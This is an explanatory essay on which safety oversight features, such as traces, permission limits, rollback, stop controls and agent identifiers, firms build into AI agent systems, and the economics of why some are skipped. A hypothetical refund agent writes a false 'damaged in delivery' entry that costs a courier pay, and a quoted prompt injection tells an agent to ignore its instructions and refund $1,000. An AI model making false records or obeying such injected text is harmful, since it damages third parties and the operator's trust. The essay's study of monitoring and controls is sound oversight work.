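# Which safety oversight features firms build into AI agent systems for their own reasons, and which they leave out

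## What do engineers and safety overseers each need from the systems that run AI agents?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are pieces of software that let it run code, look things up, change records or send messages. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for engineering teams, gives an agent three parts: a large language model that decides what to do next, the tools, and written instructions. The model picks a tool, reads the result and picks again until it finishes, fails or reaches a limit on the number of turns. A simple chatbot is not an agent in this sense because it changes nothing outside the conversation.

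ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports on a poll of more than 2,500 industry leaders. Nearly two-thirds had agents in operation, and 74% had shut down or rolled back one that dealt with customers. Sinch, which commissioned the poll, sells customer-messaging services and has a commercial interest in the subject, but even a much lower figure would explain why firms want to see what their agents are doing and be able to stop them.

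Agent infrastructure is the software around the model that gives an agent its tools and access, records what it does, and can limit, stop or undo it. (*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) is among the papers that call it the harness.) Firms need this software for operational reliability, which means that the system dependably does what its operator wants, without failures that harm the operator. People who work on AI safety want much of the same software for safety oversight, which is the ability of people inside or outside the firm to detect, investigate, stop and correct harmful agent behaviour, including harm to people other than the operator. An oversight feature is any part of the infrastructure or of company practice that serves safety oversight, whatever the firm's reason for building it.

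A firm that is only trying to make its agents reliable will still build some safety oversight features, build others in part, and skip the rest unless a law, court, insurer or customer demands them.

### One refund, step by step

For example, a customer might tell an online shop that a coffee machine arrived broken and ask for an $80 refund. The shop's agent reads the message, looks up the account, marks the order "damaged in delivery", issues the refund through the payment system, and emails a confirmation. OpenAI's guide gives refund approval as an example of a task that suits an agent. Four kinds of control can apply during this process.

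| Step | Log entry | Permission check | Saved earlier state | Stop control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the request | The message, the time, a number for the run | Which inbox the agent may open | Not needed | A filter that halts the run on a suspicious message |
| Look up the account | The query and the records that came back | This customer's account only, without power to edit | Not needed | A cap on failed searches, after which a person takes over |
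| Change the order record | Old value, new value, the agent's stated reason | Which fields the agent may edit | A copy of the record before the change | A pause if the change breaks a shop rule |
| Issue the payment | Amount, card, the policy that allowed it, the payment system's reply | A ceiling of, say, $100 without human approval | A copy of the accounts, which will not bring the money back | A hold before the money leaves |
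| Send the email | Text and address | Only the address on the account | No use once the email has gone | A short delay in which staff can cancel |

The log entries form a trace, the linked record of all steps in one run, with their order, timing, inputs and outputs. Each timed step is a span, which *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes as having a start, an end, a parent step and some labels. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample log from a refund that several cooperating agents handle. One agent finds the customer eligible because the product was defective. A third of a second later, the refund system rejects the request because the eligibility agent had labelled a field "reason" where the system expected "refund_reason_code". A shared run number on the entries lets an engineer work back from the rejected refund to the wrong label. This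 ability to work out what a running system is doing from the data it emits is called observability.

A permission limit restricts what an agent may read, change or do without approval. Software outside the model must enforce the limit, because customers can send messages that could manipulate the model. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message telling an agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. Even if the model tried to issue that refund, a payment system with a $100 ceiling would block it. The guide advises engineers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can change data, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. It lists large refunds among the actions that should go to a human until the firm has more confidence in the agent.

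Rollback means returning files, data or software to an earlier state after a bad change. It can restore an order record but cannot unsend an email, so it matters when the stop control acts. Wang and colleagues tested this on 32 small tasks, some of them order processing, running each task three times. In 72 of the 96 runs they planted an error, such as selecting the wrong order or skipping the policy check. A run passed only if the final records were right and the agent had done nothing unsafe along the way. Without any intervention, 25% of runs passed. When the agent could repair its work after failing a final check, the records were right in 99% of runs, but only 50% passed, because in the other half the agent had already taken an unsafe step that repair could not undo. Adding a monitor that interrupted the agent mid-run raised the pass rate to 85%. That monitor caught every planted error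 and raised no false alarms, which firms should not expect of their own monitors. The finding about timing is more likely to hold elsewhere, because a control that acts after a payment is made is too late to prevent it.

### The engineer's questions

The engineer who looks after this agent needs to know why a run failed, what it cost and how to restore service. Wang and colleagues divide the job into four stages: monitoring, noticing a problem, finding the step that caused it, and fixing it, often by returning the agent to a saved checkpoint and replaying the work from there.

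*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026), a review of what the agent-hosting platform Agentverse lacked, lists what an engineer would want: traces, spending per agent, live logs, searchable old logs, figures on speed and errors, and alerts on unexpected behaviour. It rates the lack of traces and of cost figures as high-severity gaps, and the lack of a lasting log history as a medium-severity one. Sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a similar focus. For each run, it stores the task, the model, the final status, the number of tool calls, the tokens (the units of text by which vendors usually charge) and the cost in dollars. None of those fields would show whether the shop owed the customer the money.

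Engineers have their own reasons to want more than that. Wang and colleagues describe an expenses agent that classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it, while every step reports success. Both the firm and an overseer would want to know about that error. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, lists debugging, compliance auditing and post-incident analysis as uses of the same records.

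### The overseer's questions

Suppose the coffee machine was already broken when it left the warehouse. The agent's entry, "damaged in delivery", is false, and the delivery company docks a courier's pay because of it. The customer is content and the shop's dashboard shows a successful run. An overseer, who might be a safety team inside the firm, an auditor or a government investigator, asks whether the agent did something harmful that nobody reported, who is responsible, and whether an outsider could verify the facts without relying on the shop's account.

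Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, analyses AI agents through the principal-agent problem from economics, where one party acts for another and knows things the other does not. Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. In the courier's case, people outside the shop also know less than the shop does.

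Six parties recur in these disputes. The developer builds the model or the agent product, and the deployer, here the shop, puts it into use. One company may be both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, and that deployers configure those logs, protect them from tampering and watch them for signs of trouble. The user, here the customer, gives the agent its instructions. An affected third party, such as the courier, is someone who gave the agent no instructions. External harm is loss that falls on people other than the firm and its customers and that the firm does not fully pay for.

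A regulator can impose a mandate. From January 1, 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). An insurer takes on some of the deployer's losses for a premium, so it needs to know how often the agent goes wrong.

These parties do not all need the same evidence. The courier, for example, does not need a complete list of tool calls. Shi and DiFranzo observe that an auditor needs to see permissions, past decisions and the version of the policy in force, whereas a third party may need to know only the action that involved them, the authority behind it and the name of the responsible organisation, and to have a way to get the action corrected.

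Investigators need an audit record, meaning a log that is complete, lasting and tamper-evident enough to rely on. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) calls for a record of all the agent's inputs and outputs, and suggests storing it longer where agents make purchases or help with financial decisions. Incident reports could include redacted logs, with fuller ones available if the case warrants further investigation. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) emphasizes recording the context, meaning all the text the model had before it at each step, because a manipulated input may be gone once the run is over. Engineers use debugging logs to find and fix faults, and they often keep only a sample of runs and delete it soon afterwards.

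Even when good records exist, an outsider may not know who owns an agent. The shop's agent works under the shop's name, but an agent that emails strangers may not name its owner. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that an outside authority can watch what the agent does but cannot see the customer account behind it, while the company that sells access to the model sees the account and the model calls but not the agent's tools. It proposes that the authority place distinctive text where the agent will read it, then ask the model company to search its logs for that text. This works only if the company has kept those logs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes giving every running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier and deciding in advance who answers for its actions.

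### The overseer's wish list

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes three measures to meet needs like these. One is an agent identifier, a mark on an agent's outputs that lets certain parties see that an agent is involved, and perhaps which one. The identifier can link to an "agent card" with details of the underlying system, its permissions and the people responsible. If a regulator heard that an agent was running financial scams, it could match the identifier on the transactions to a card and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

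Real-time monitoring checks an agent's behaviour as it happens and can flag or block it. It suits clear rules, such as a spending cap. It also requires no storage. Chan and colleagues compare it to a chat filter that deletes an abusive message without keeping the conversation. A shop could therefore monitor every refund and have no records to give an investigator a week later.

Activity logs fill that gap. Deployers can keep them, and so can the companies that provide the agent's tools, such as the shop's payment processor. Because some harms emerge slowly, the logs may have to outlast the agent. Detailed logs cost more, take expertise to read and can amount to surveillance of the people the agent serves. Chan and colleagues would therefore match the detail to the risk and give each party only the access it needs. They present the measures as options for study and do not call for immediate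 adoption. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that Chan and colleagues did not build a working audit system.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer list, describing nine types of "agent infrastructure". It uses the term more narrowly, to mean shared systems outside the agent that shape how it interacts with the world.

- For attributing actions: identity binding, which ties an agent to a legal person; certification of its properties; and agent IDs.
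- For shaping interactions: agent channels, which separate agents' traffic from everyone else's so that a service can shut off one and not the other; oversight layers, through which a person or a trusted program can reject an action; protocols for communication between agents; and commitment devices such as escrow.
- For responding to trouble: incident reporting and rollbacks.

The nine differ in whom they help. Oversight layers and rollbacks are useful to a firm even if nobody else adopts them, while an agent ID is of little use until other parties recognise it. Records of how often overseers reject an agent's actions could also help insurers price the risk. Chan, Wei and colleagues leave open whether the market will supply enough oversight layers, because an AI company could hesitate to let users limit agent activities it profits from, such as making financial transactions or viewing advertisements.

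### Having a feature and having it in a usable form

Whether an oversight feature exists is a separate question from whether it is complete, durable and open enough to serve someone outside the firm. For example, two firms can both truthfully report that they log their agents. One stores a tenth of its runs for two weeks in a database that its engineers can edit. The other records every run that moved money, keeps those records for several years in a form that exposes tampering, and has a procedure for showing a courier the entry that caused them to lose pay.

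Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, and noted which functions a reader could clearly identify. Monitoring or traces were clear in 37 documents, a checkpoint before consequential actions in 6, and a way to reverse or repair an action in 2. A way for a person to challenge an action was clear in only one, which dealt with the design of contestable AI in general and described no running agent. The counts cannot show how common any feature is in practice, because one coder did most of the work, the sample favoured documents rich in technical detail, and firms may have controls that they do not publish.

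## When does an oversight feature pay for itself?

The shop with the refund agent will pay for an oversight feature if the feature saves the shop more than it costs. Suppose the agent goes wrong n times a year, and a feature such as a second check on delivery claims would prevent a share r of those failures. Each failure costs the firm an amount F in mistaken refunds, staff time and lost custom. It costs other people, such as the couriers who lose pay, an amount E. Through compensation, fines or higher insurance premiums, the firm ends up paying a share s of E. If the feature costs c a year, the firm gains by adopting it when

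r × n × (F + s × E) > c

and society as a whole gains when

r × n × (F + E) > c.

The two conditions differ only in s. They coincide if nobody outside the firm gets hurt, or if the firm pays for all the harm it does.

If a feature prevents 50 of 100 failures a year, and F is $2,000, E is $8,000 and s is one-tenth, each prevented failure saves the firm $2,800 and society $10,000. The feature is therefore worth $140,000 a year to the firm and $500,000 to society. It pays for itself only if it costs the firm less than $140,000 a year.

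| Yearly cost | Firm's net gain | Society's net gain | Outcome without a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $40,000 | $400,000 | The firm adopts it |
| $300,000 | –$160,000 | $200,000 | The firm skips it, though it is worth having |
| $600,000 | –$460,000 | –$100,000 | The firm skips it, and nobody should want it |

The $100,000 feature is an alignment windfall, meaning a safety measure that also raises the firm's profit in the near term. Mandating it would add nothing, and mandating the $600,000 feature would waste money. A mandate helps only with the $300,000 feature, which the firm would not buy on its own unless s rose above one-half.

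Features differ in how their benefits divide between F and E. A searchable trace mostly saves engineers' time, which counts toward F. A procedure that lets couriers challenge an entry saves the shop almost nothing directly. If it prevented the same 50 losses of $8,000 each, it would be worth $400,000 to society but only $40,000 to the shop.

The share s is often small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. A courier who does not know that an agent wrote "damaged in delivery" will not ask the shop for the lost pay. Harm to customers is more likely to cost the firm money, because customers can leave. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the economics of accidents and concludes that markets deter harm to customers better than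 harm to third parties. Markets deter harm to customers less well when those customers cannot judge how safe the product is.

Besides software and storage, the cost c includes any loss of the agent's autonomy. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that human oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work on its own. If a person must approve every refund, the shop still does much of the work it wanted to hand over. Such losses are part of the alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance that comes with a safer system.

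External harm affects whether firms use an agent at all, as well as which controls they choose. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm deciding how much AI to deploy when deployment exposes it to security breaches. When outsiders bear part of the loss from a breach, the firm deploys at least as much AI as a planner who counted everyone's losses would, and sometimes more.

### How far a firm takes a feature

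The shop must also decide how complete and durable to make a feature such as logging. It will keep improving the feature until spending another dollar would save it less than a dollar. Because it counts only its own savings, it may stop well before an overseer would want it to.

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked this out for computer security. In their model, v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and L is the firm's loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. Spending z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), with each dollar helping less than the one before. The firm chooses z to make

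[v – S(z, v)] × L – z

as large as possible.

"The Economics of Information Security Investment" uses S = v/(αz + 1) as one of its functions for the chance of a successful attack. Here z is the amount the firm spends on protection, v is the chance if it spends nothing, and α measures how much protection a dollar buys. If v is 1, α is 0.00001 and a successful attack would cost the firm $400,000, its best choice is to spend $100,000, which cuts the chance to one-half. A second $100,000 would cut the chance to one-third and reduce the firm's expected loss by only about $67,000.

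If the same attacks would also cost outsiders an expected $1.2 million, none of which the firm pays, the total expected loss is $1.6 million. The formula then gives a best spending level of $300,000, which cuts the chance to one-quarter. The firm could truthfully report on a survey that it has a security programme, but it spends only a third of that $300,000.

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for two families of functions, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on protection. That figure is a poor guide to agent infrastructure. It depends on the chosen functions, and under looser conditions the justified share can reach 100%. The model also covers a single period and a single threat, treats the firm as indifferent to risk, leaves out catastrophic losses and assumes that new protection has no fixed cost. But a firm without a tamper-evident archive faces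 a large set-up cost before it can store one record, so it may build nothing, while a firm that already has an archive may extend it cheaply.

In the same model, the most vulnerable systems do not always get the most protection. With the second family of functions and the same values of L and α, the firm spends money only when v is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Above that range, protection costs too much for what it achieves. An agent that takes messages from any stranger could be above that range, and the firm might then accept the losses, including those that other people bear.

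*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a similar curve to study a developer that sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, since an agency with fewer costly accidents can take sales from its rivals. The developer may spend too little, because it bargains with the agencies over access fees and receives only part of what its safety work is worth to them.

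This is some reason to expect deployers to address failures that hurt their own business. It is weaker evidence about failures that hurt outsiders, because Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, and the model excludes catastrophes. The investment in the model is also training data rather than logs or permission limits, but the point about developers probably carries over. A tracing tool built into an agent product could help every deployer, while the developer collects only part of the benefit.

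### Why rare disasters are different

If a firm worth $1 billion runs agents that have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, the expected harm is $50 million a year. The firm cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $1 million a year, and s, the share of the expected harm it bears, cannot exceed 2% however strict the courts are. A feature that halved the risk would be worth $25 million a year to society and at most $500,000 a year to the firm.

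Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one. A party with few assets therefore takes too little care and takes up activities it should avoid. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses and underspends on the plant's safety.

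How much care an injurer with limited assets takes depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell shows that an injurer with very few assets then takes no care, and that care rises with assets. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if its care fell short of a legal standard. Because meeting the standard removes all liability, some injurers will meet it even though their assets could not cover the harm.

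Compulsory insurance can make a firm pay for the harm it is expected to cause, but only if insurers can see how careful the firm is. If they cannot, Shavell (2005) finds in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, insurance may make the firm less careful. He adds that financial requirements can keep firms with few assets out of an activity they ought to be free to pursue.

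The number of judgment-proof AI firms is open to dispute. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, finds little evidence that the major developers are judgment-proof. A start-up that builds agents on a major developer's model is more likely to be. But even a rich company can neglect rare disasters, because its managers hold their posts for a few years and answer to investors every quarter, and because people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero. Trout notes that older firms in industries that have already had a catastrophe handle such risks better.

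Engineers also struggle to justify protection against something that has never happened. With 100 failures a year, the shop can try a new check for a few months and count the difference, but no firm can run that trial on a 1-in-1,000 event. A stop control that the shop added for bad refunds might also halt something much worse, though the shop won't have designed or tested it for that.

### When protection depends on other firms

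So far each firm's risk has depended on its own precautions. But agents that exchange messages or share tools can also pass problems to one another. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) study this kind of risk in *Interdependent Security*, starting with airlines deciding whether to screen baggage when unscreened bags may arrive from other airlines.

In their two-firm example, an unprotected firm has a 20% chance of causing itself a loss of 1,000. If the other firm is unprotected, there is also a 10% chance that it causes the first firm the same loss. Protection costs 185 and removes only the risk that a firm causes itself. If the other firm is protected, it makes sense to pay 185 to avoid an expected loss of 200. If the other firm is unprotected, paying brings the total expected cost to 285, compared with 280 for doing nothing. Both firms would be better off if both were protected, at 185 each instead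 of 280, but if both start unprotected, neither gains by protecting itself alone.

Unprotected firms weaken each other's incentive to buy protection more on computer networks than among airlines, because a bomb can destroy only one plane while a virus can reach every machine. With the same numbers, Kunreuther and Heal's network formula implies that a firm would pay at most 180 for protection with two firms, about 77 with ten and about 1 with fifty, if none of the others is protected. The incentive approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

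The model rests on strong assumptions. In it, all firms are alike and know the risks exactly, each firm protects itself fully or not at all, and a second loss does no further damage. The most important assumption for agents is that protection does nothing against trouble that comes through a partner. A payment ceiling breaks that assumption because it blocks a bad refund whether the instruction came from a customer or from a supplier's agent. The model fits better where a firm vets only its own agents and trusts whatever its partners' agents send.

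Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* explains that once every airline checks baggage thoroughly, none has an incentive to stop. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an industry association could get firms to that point by making protection a condition of membership and letting members refuse business from outsiders. A regulation could do the same. Either rule would leave all the firms better off, unlike paying to protect couriers. The association has no such reason to require a feature that benefits only people outside the industry.

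### Reputation, customers and staff

Several forces can lead a firm to build more oversight than its direct losses would justify. After a scandal over docked pay, the shop could lose customers who never used the refund agent. This raises s in the inequality, because the firm now bears some of the harm to outsiders as lost sales. Trout reports that reputation can make up for what buyers cannot see about a product's safety, but that it works less well as the number of competitors grows. Firms also share a reputation, so a disaster at one AI company could damage the whole industry, and each company would bear only part of the damage from its own carelessness.

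Business customers can ask for features directly. A bank might refuse to sign with an agent company that doesn't keep complete logs, and the lost contract would be part of the cost of not keeping them. But the bank will ask for what protects the bank, so it may want to inspect the records itself and not care whether a third party can.

Employees may care about outsiders' welfare for its own sake. If engineers would resign over a missing safeguard, or accept lower pay to work somewhere more careful, a profit-seeking firm has a reason to provide that safeguard. It is unclear how much this matters for logs and stop controls. Staff can press only for safeguards they know are missing, and the people who see the shop's dashboard may never hear from a courier.

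Competition can also discourage firms from investing in oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals. It notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, and that evidence on whether those measures work in the long run is limited.

### How to tell what a firm would have skipped

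Nobody can observe the same firm both with and without a mandate at the same time. A firm that has a feature will often say it would have built it anyway, and a firm that opposes a rule has reason to exaggerate the cost. Researchers therefore have to infer the case they can't observe from how firms behave.

One way to estimate a mandate's effect on adoption is to compare firms before and after it takes effect with similar firms it doesn't cover. Suppose the share of firms that keep audit records rises from 40% to 80% in a sector with a new rule, and from 40% to 55% in a sector without one. The difference-in-differences estimate is that the rule added 25 percentage points, because 15 points of the 40-point rise would probably have happened anyway. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) proposes this design for government purchasing rules that reach comparable sectors at different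 times, but cautions that the sectors may differ in how risky their work is and how well their institutions can respond.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) studies a good natural experiment, a law Texas passed in 2001 that, as the American Economic Association summarises it, made oil and gas drillers buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. Small firms' environmental records improved substantially and their output fell, with most of the lost production moving to larger firms that had better records. The judgment-proof account predicts these results. They also complicate any study of agents, because an industry's average can improve when weak firms shrink or leave, as well as when firms add safeguards.

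In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard at or below what firms already do has no effect on their spending. If a mandate changes nothing, it is therefore hard to tell whether firms needed a rule. They may already have been doing enough, or the regulator may have set the standard too low.

Expected regulation can produce the same null result. If adoption in the regulated sector had already risen from 20% to 40% because firms saw the rule coming, a study that starts at 40% will wrongly attribute those 20 points to the market. If firms in the comparison sector expect to be regulated next, they will start preparing too, which shrinks the estimate further. The usual remedy is to measure adoption every year, starting before anyone proposed the rule. There may be no such period for AI agents, since legislators were debating AI rules before agents built on language models came into wide use.

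Another test compares features within the same firms. If the inequality is right, firms should readily adopt features that mostly reduce F and neglect those that mostly reduce E. Shi and DiFranzo's review of published documents found traces far more often than ways to challenge an action, which fits this pattern. A researcher would have to rule out simpler explanations, for example that the neglected feature is more expensive or that nobody has yet worked out how to build it. Expected regulation also distorts the comparison when lawmakers favour some features over others. Firms that expect a rule on logs but none on appeals will build logs first, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that they did so to meet a business need.

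Prices give more direct evidence. If a vendor charges extra for keeping logs longer than 30 days, the customers who pay value longer storage at least that much. If the vendor halves the price and few more sign up, most of the others value it at less than the new price. Buyers may be paying partly to prepare for a future law, so it is useful to compare customers whom a pending law would cover with otherwise similar customers whom it would not.

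Default settings are harder to interpret. A firm that leaves full logging switched on may want the logs, or may never have looked at the setting. Changing a default is better evidence of what a firm wants, whether it turns logging off to save money or pays to store logs for longer. A vendor that sells in many countries may also set a single default to meet the strictest law it expects, and customers not covered by that law will then appear to have chosen long storage themselves.

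## Why did firms adopt logging and tracing without being told to?

Firms were tracing ordinary web services years before legislators began debating rules for AI agents, so their reasons for doing so show what they will pay for when they have no AI regulation to prepare for.

Suppose a customer of an online shop opens the "my orders" page and it takes nine seconds to load. One program receives the click, a second checks the login, a third fetches the order and a fourth looks up the delivery in a database. Each runs on its own machine and keeps its own log, which mixes this customer's click with thousands of others. The first program's log shows a nine-second wait. The database's log shows many slow queries but nothing that connects any of them to this customer.

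The largest web companies had this problem on a huge scale. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how one Google search could involve thousands of machines, with separate services for advertisements, spelling, images and news. Teams added and changed services from week to week, so an engineer looking at a slow search might not know which ones had taken part. Nobody understood every service in detail, and a slowdown could come from an unrelated program on the same machines, so even the most experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong about the cause.

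### How a trace identifier finds the fault

Dapper was Google's internal tracing system. It gives a request a trace identifier, a random 64-bit number that is almost certainly unique. Each span, or timed step, has a number of its own. When one program calls another, it passes along the trace identifier and its own span number, and the second program records that span number as its "parent". Dapper later gathers every entry with the same trace identifier and uses the parent numbers to rebuild the chain of calls. For the slow page, the result might look like this:

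| Span | Parent | Work | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Load the "my orders" page | 9.0 seconds |
| 2 | 1 | Check the login | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 1 | Fetch the order | 8.7 seconds |
| 4 | 3 | Look up the delivery in the database | 8.5 seconds |

The engineer can now see that the database accounts for nearly all of the delay, but the trace may not show why the database was slow. As Sigelman and colleagues acknowledge, a request can be slow just because it was queued behind other requests.

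### What tracing cost Google

Dapper's designers worried that teams would switch it off if it slowed their services. They put the tracing code into a few software libraries that nearly all Google programs already used, so most teams had nothing to write. Creating and closing a span took about 200 billionths of a second, and the average span took up 426 bytes in storage. Even so, tracing every request noticeably slowed the busiest services. The designers measured the effect on a group of web-search machines:

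| Share of requests traced | Change in average response time | Change in requests handled |
|---|---|---|
| All | +16.3% | –1.48% |
| 1 in 4 | +6.38% | –0.30% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.12% | –0.08% |
| 1 in 1,024 | –0.20% | –0.06% |

The measurement error was 2.5% for response time and 0.15% for requests handled, so the effects in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero.

The first production version of Dapper traced an average of one request in 1,024. That is enough for a busy service. If a service handles 10,000 requests a second and one in a thousand fails, ten requests fail each second and Dapper records one of those failures about every 100 seconds. The same rate would be useless to the refund shop, which has 100 failures a year and would record about one per decade. Sigelman and colleagues note that services with less traffic can tolerate the overhead of tracing every request.

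In the firm's choice set out earlier, Google had made the cost c very small for each team, while the savings could be large. The team that ran Google's system for reviewing advertisements estimated that Dapper had helped it cut response times by a factor of about a hundred. About 200 engineers used Dapper's main interface on a typical weekday. A few service owners turned tracing off because they worried about the overhead, but it was turned back on in every case once someone measured the overhead.

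### From one company's tool to a common standard

Other firms copied the design. Twitter's engineers built a basic version of Dapper during a Hack Week, and Twitter released the resulting tool, Zipkin, as open-source software in 2012. Twitter's *Distributed Systems Tracing with Zipkin* says Zipkin exposed slow database queries, unnecessary requests and incorrect timeouts, and that it made Twitter faster overall.

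Uber built its own tracing tool, Jaeger, as it split its software into smaller services. Uber had about 500 services in autumn 2015 and more than 2,000 by early 2017, according to Uber (2017). An earlier tool could record that one service had called another but could not follow the request beyond that. Jaeger was harder to introduce than Dapper because Uber's services used four main programming languages and several ways of communicating, and the team had to write tracing libraries for each language. Like Google and Twitter, Uber kept only a sample of traces, because recording all of them could have produced far more traffic than the business itself.

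Tracing code has to be added to every program it covers, so a firm that changed its monitoring tool might have to rewrite that code everywhere. Two open-source projects, OpenTracing and OpenCensus, each tried to solve this with a common way of producing traces, but developers had to choose between them. In 2019 the two merged to form OpenTelemetry, with early committee members from Google, LightStep, Microsoft and Uber. Sigelman, the first author of the Dapper paper, had co-created OpenTracing. *A brief history of OpenTelemetry so far* (Sigelman and McLean, 2019) explains that the industry needed to share the work of adding tracing code to its software, and gives no legal or regulatory reason for the merger.

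A common standard lowers c again, because the makers of a database or a web framework can add the tracing code once for all their users. The standard also makes monitoring vendors easier to replace. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the nonprofit that hosts OpenTelemetry, gave the project its highest maturity rating in May 2026. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026) reports more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies, and 1.36 billion downloads of the JavaScript package in a year. The download figure is a poor measure of how many firms use the package, since automated systems can download it many times a day.

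Grafana Labs (2026) collected 1,363 survey responses from engineers and technology leaders in 76 countries between October 2025 and January 2026. Of the respondents' organisations, 57% used OpenTelemetry for metrics (running totals and averages, such as errors per minute), 50% for traces and 48% for logs. The most common reasons for choosing it were ease of adoption (41%) and the freedom to switch vendors (37%). The survey probably overstates use among firms in general, because Grafana Labs sells monitoring tools built on open-source software and found its respondents online and at industry events. The reasons also explain why firms chose OpenTelemetry over other formats, but not why they wanted to monitor their systems at all.

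### Why agents need tracing more than web pages do

A web service usually follows the same path each time it receives the same request, so an engineer can often reproduce a failure by repeating the request. An agent is non-deterministic, so the same request can lead to different steps on different runs. An agent that chooses among three tools at each of five steps has 243 possible paths. The engineer may never see the faulty path again, so the trace may be the only record of what happened.

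An agent's delays can also have several causes. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* gives the example of an agent that takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The model or a tool might have been slow, or the agent might have been stuck retrying a failed step. Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents*, a monitoring vendor's guide, says agents are hard to debug because they are non-deterministic and spread work across tools and other agents.

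An agent trace has the same tree structure as a Dapper trace. For the refund agent, the top span would cover the whole run, with a span below it for each call to the model and each use of a tool, such as the order lookup and the payment. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI set common names for the information in these spans, including the model used, the number of input and output tokens, and the name of each tool. The conventions also cover the full text of prompts, answers, tool calls and tool results, but this text is recorded only if the firm opts in. If a shop has not opted in, its trace could show that the agent used the payment tool, how long it took and how many tokens the run used, but not the customer's message or the agent's false entry, "damaged in delivery".

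Agreed names matter because monitoring software searches for them. If an agent records its token count under a name that a dashboard doesn't recognise, the dashboard can show zero without any error message. In 2023 and early 2024, before OpenTelemetry had a group working on generative AI, several vendors and open-source projects invented their own names. The result was a split like the earlier one between OpenTracing and OpenCensus, and the industry has started to repair it in a similar way. The May issue of Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) describes new software that translates two of the rival formats, OpenInference and OpenLLMetry, into OpenTelemetry's names. Arize, the company behind OpenInference, has offered to donate its tracing code to OpenTelemetry.

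The conventions are still unfinished. Greptime's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) lists changes in five successive releases. One renamed the field for the model's provider, and later ones added evaluation results, document retrieval, reasoning tokens and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository so that the group could revise them without waiting for OpenTelemetry's main release schedule, according to the June issue of Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that they still had "Development" status in August and that the new repository had no official release. In November, CNCF announced that Jaeger was previewing experimental features for traces from AI applications.

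Firms began tracing their agents before the standard had settled, just as Google, Twitter and Uber had adopted tracing before OpenTelemetry. But the programme of Observability Summit North America (2026) describes adoption of the conventions as uneven, so an auditor who compares traces from two firms cannot yet assume that both contain the same fields.

### How many firms trace their agents?

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports on a public survey that drew 1,340 responses between November 18 and December 2, 2025. LangChain makes software for building agents and sells a product for monitoring and evaluating them. Of the respondents, 57.3% had agents in production.

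| Practice | All respondents | Those with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
| Tracing of individual steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
| Offline evaluation | 52.4% | Not reported |
| Online evaluation | 37.3% | 44.8% |

An offline evaluation runs the agent on a set of test cases, usually before release. An online evaluation scores the agent's work in real use.

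The two columns together imply that roughly 82% of respondents without agents in production had some observability, and about 49% had step-level tracing. Step-level tracing is much more common among respondents with agents in production, which fits the idea that live failures create demand for it. But good tracing may also make it easier for teams to get an agent into production. Company size could also explain the difference, since large companies were more likely to have agents in production and may have bigger budgets for monitoring.

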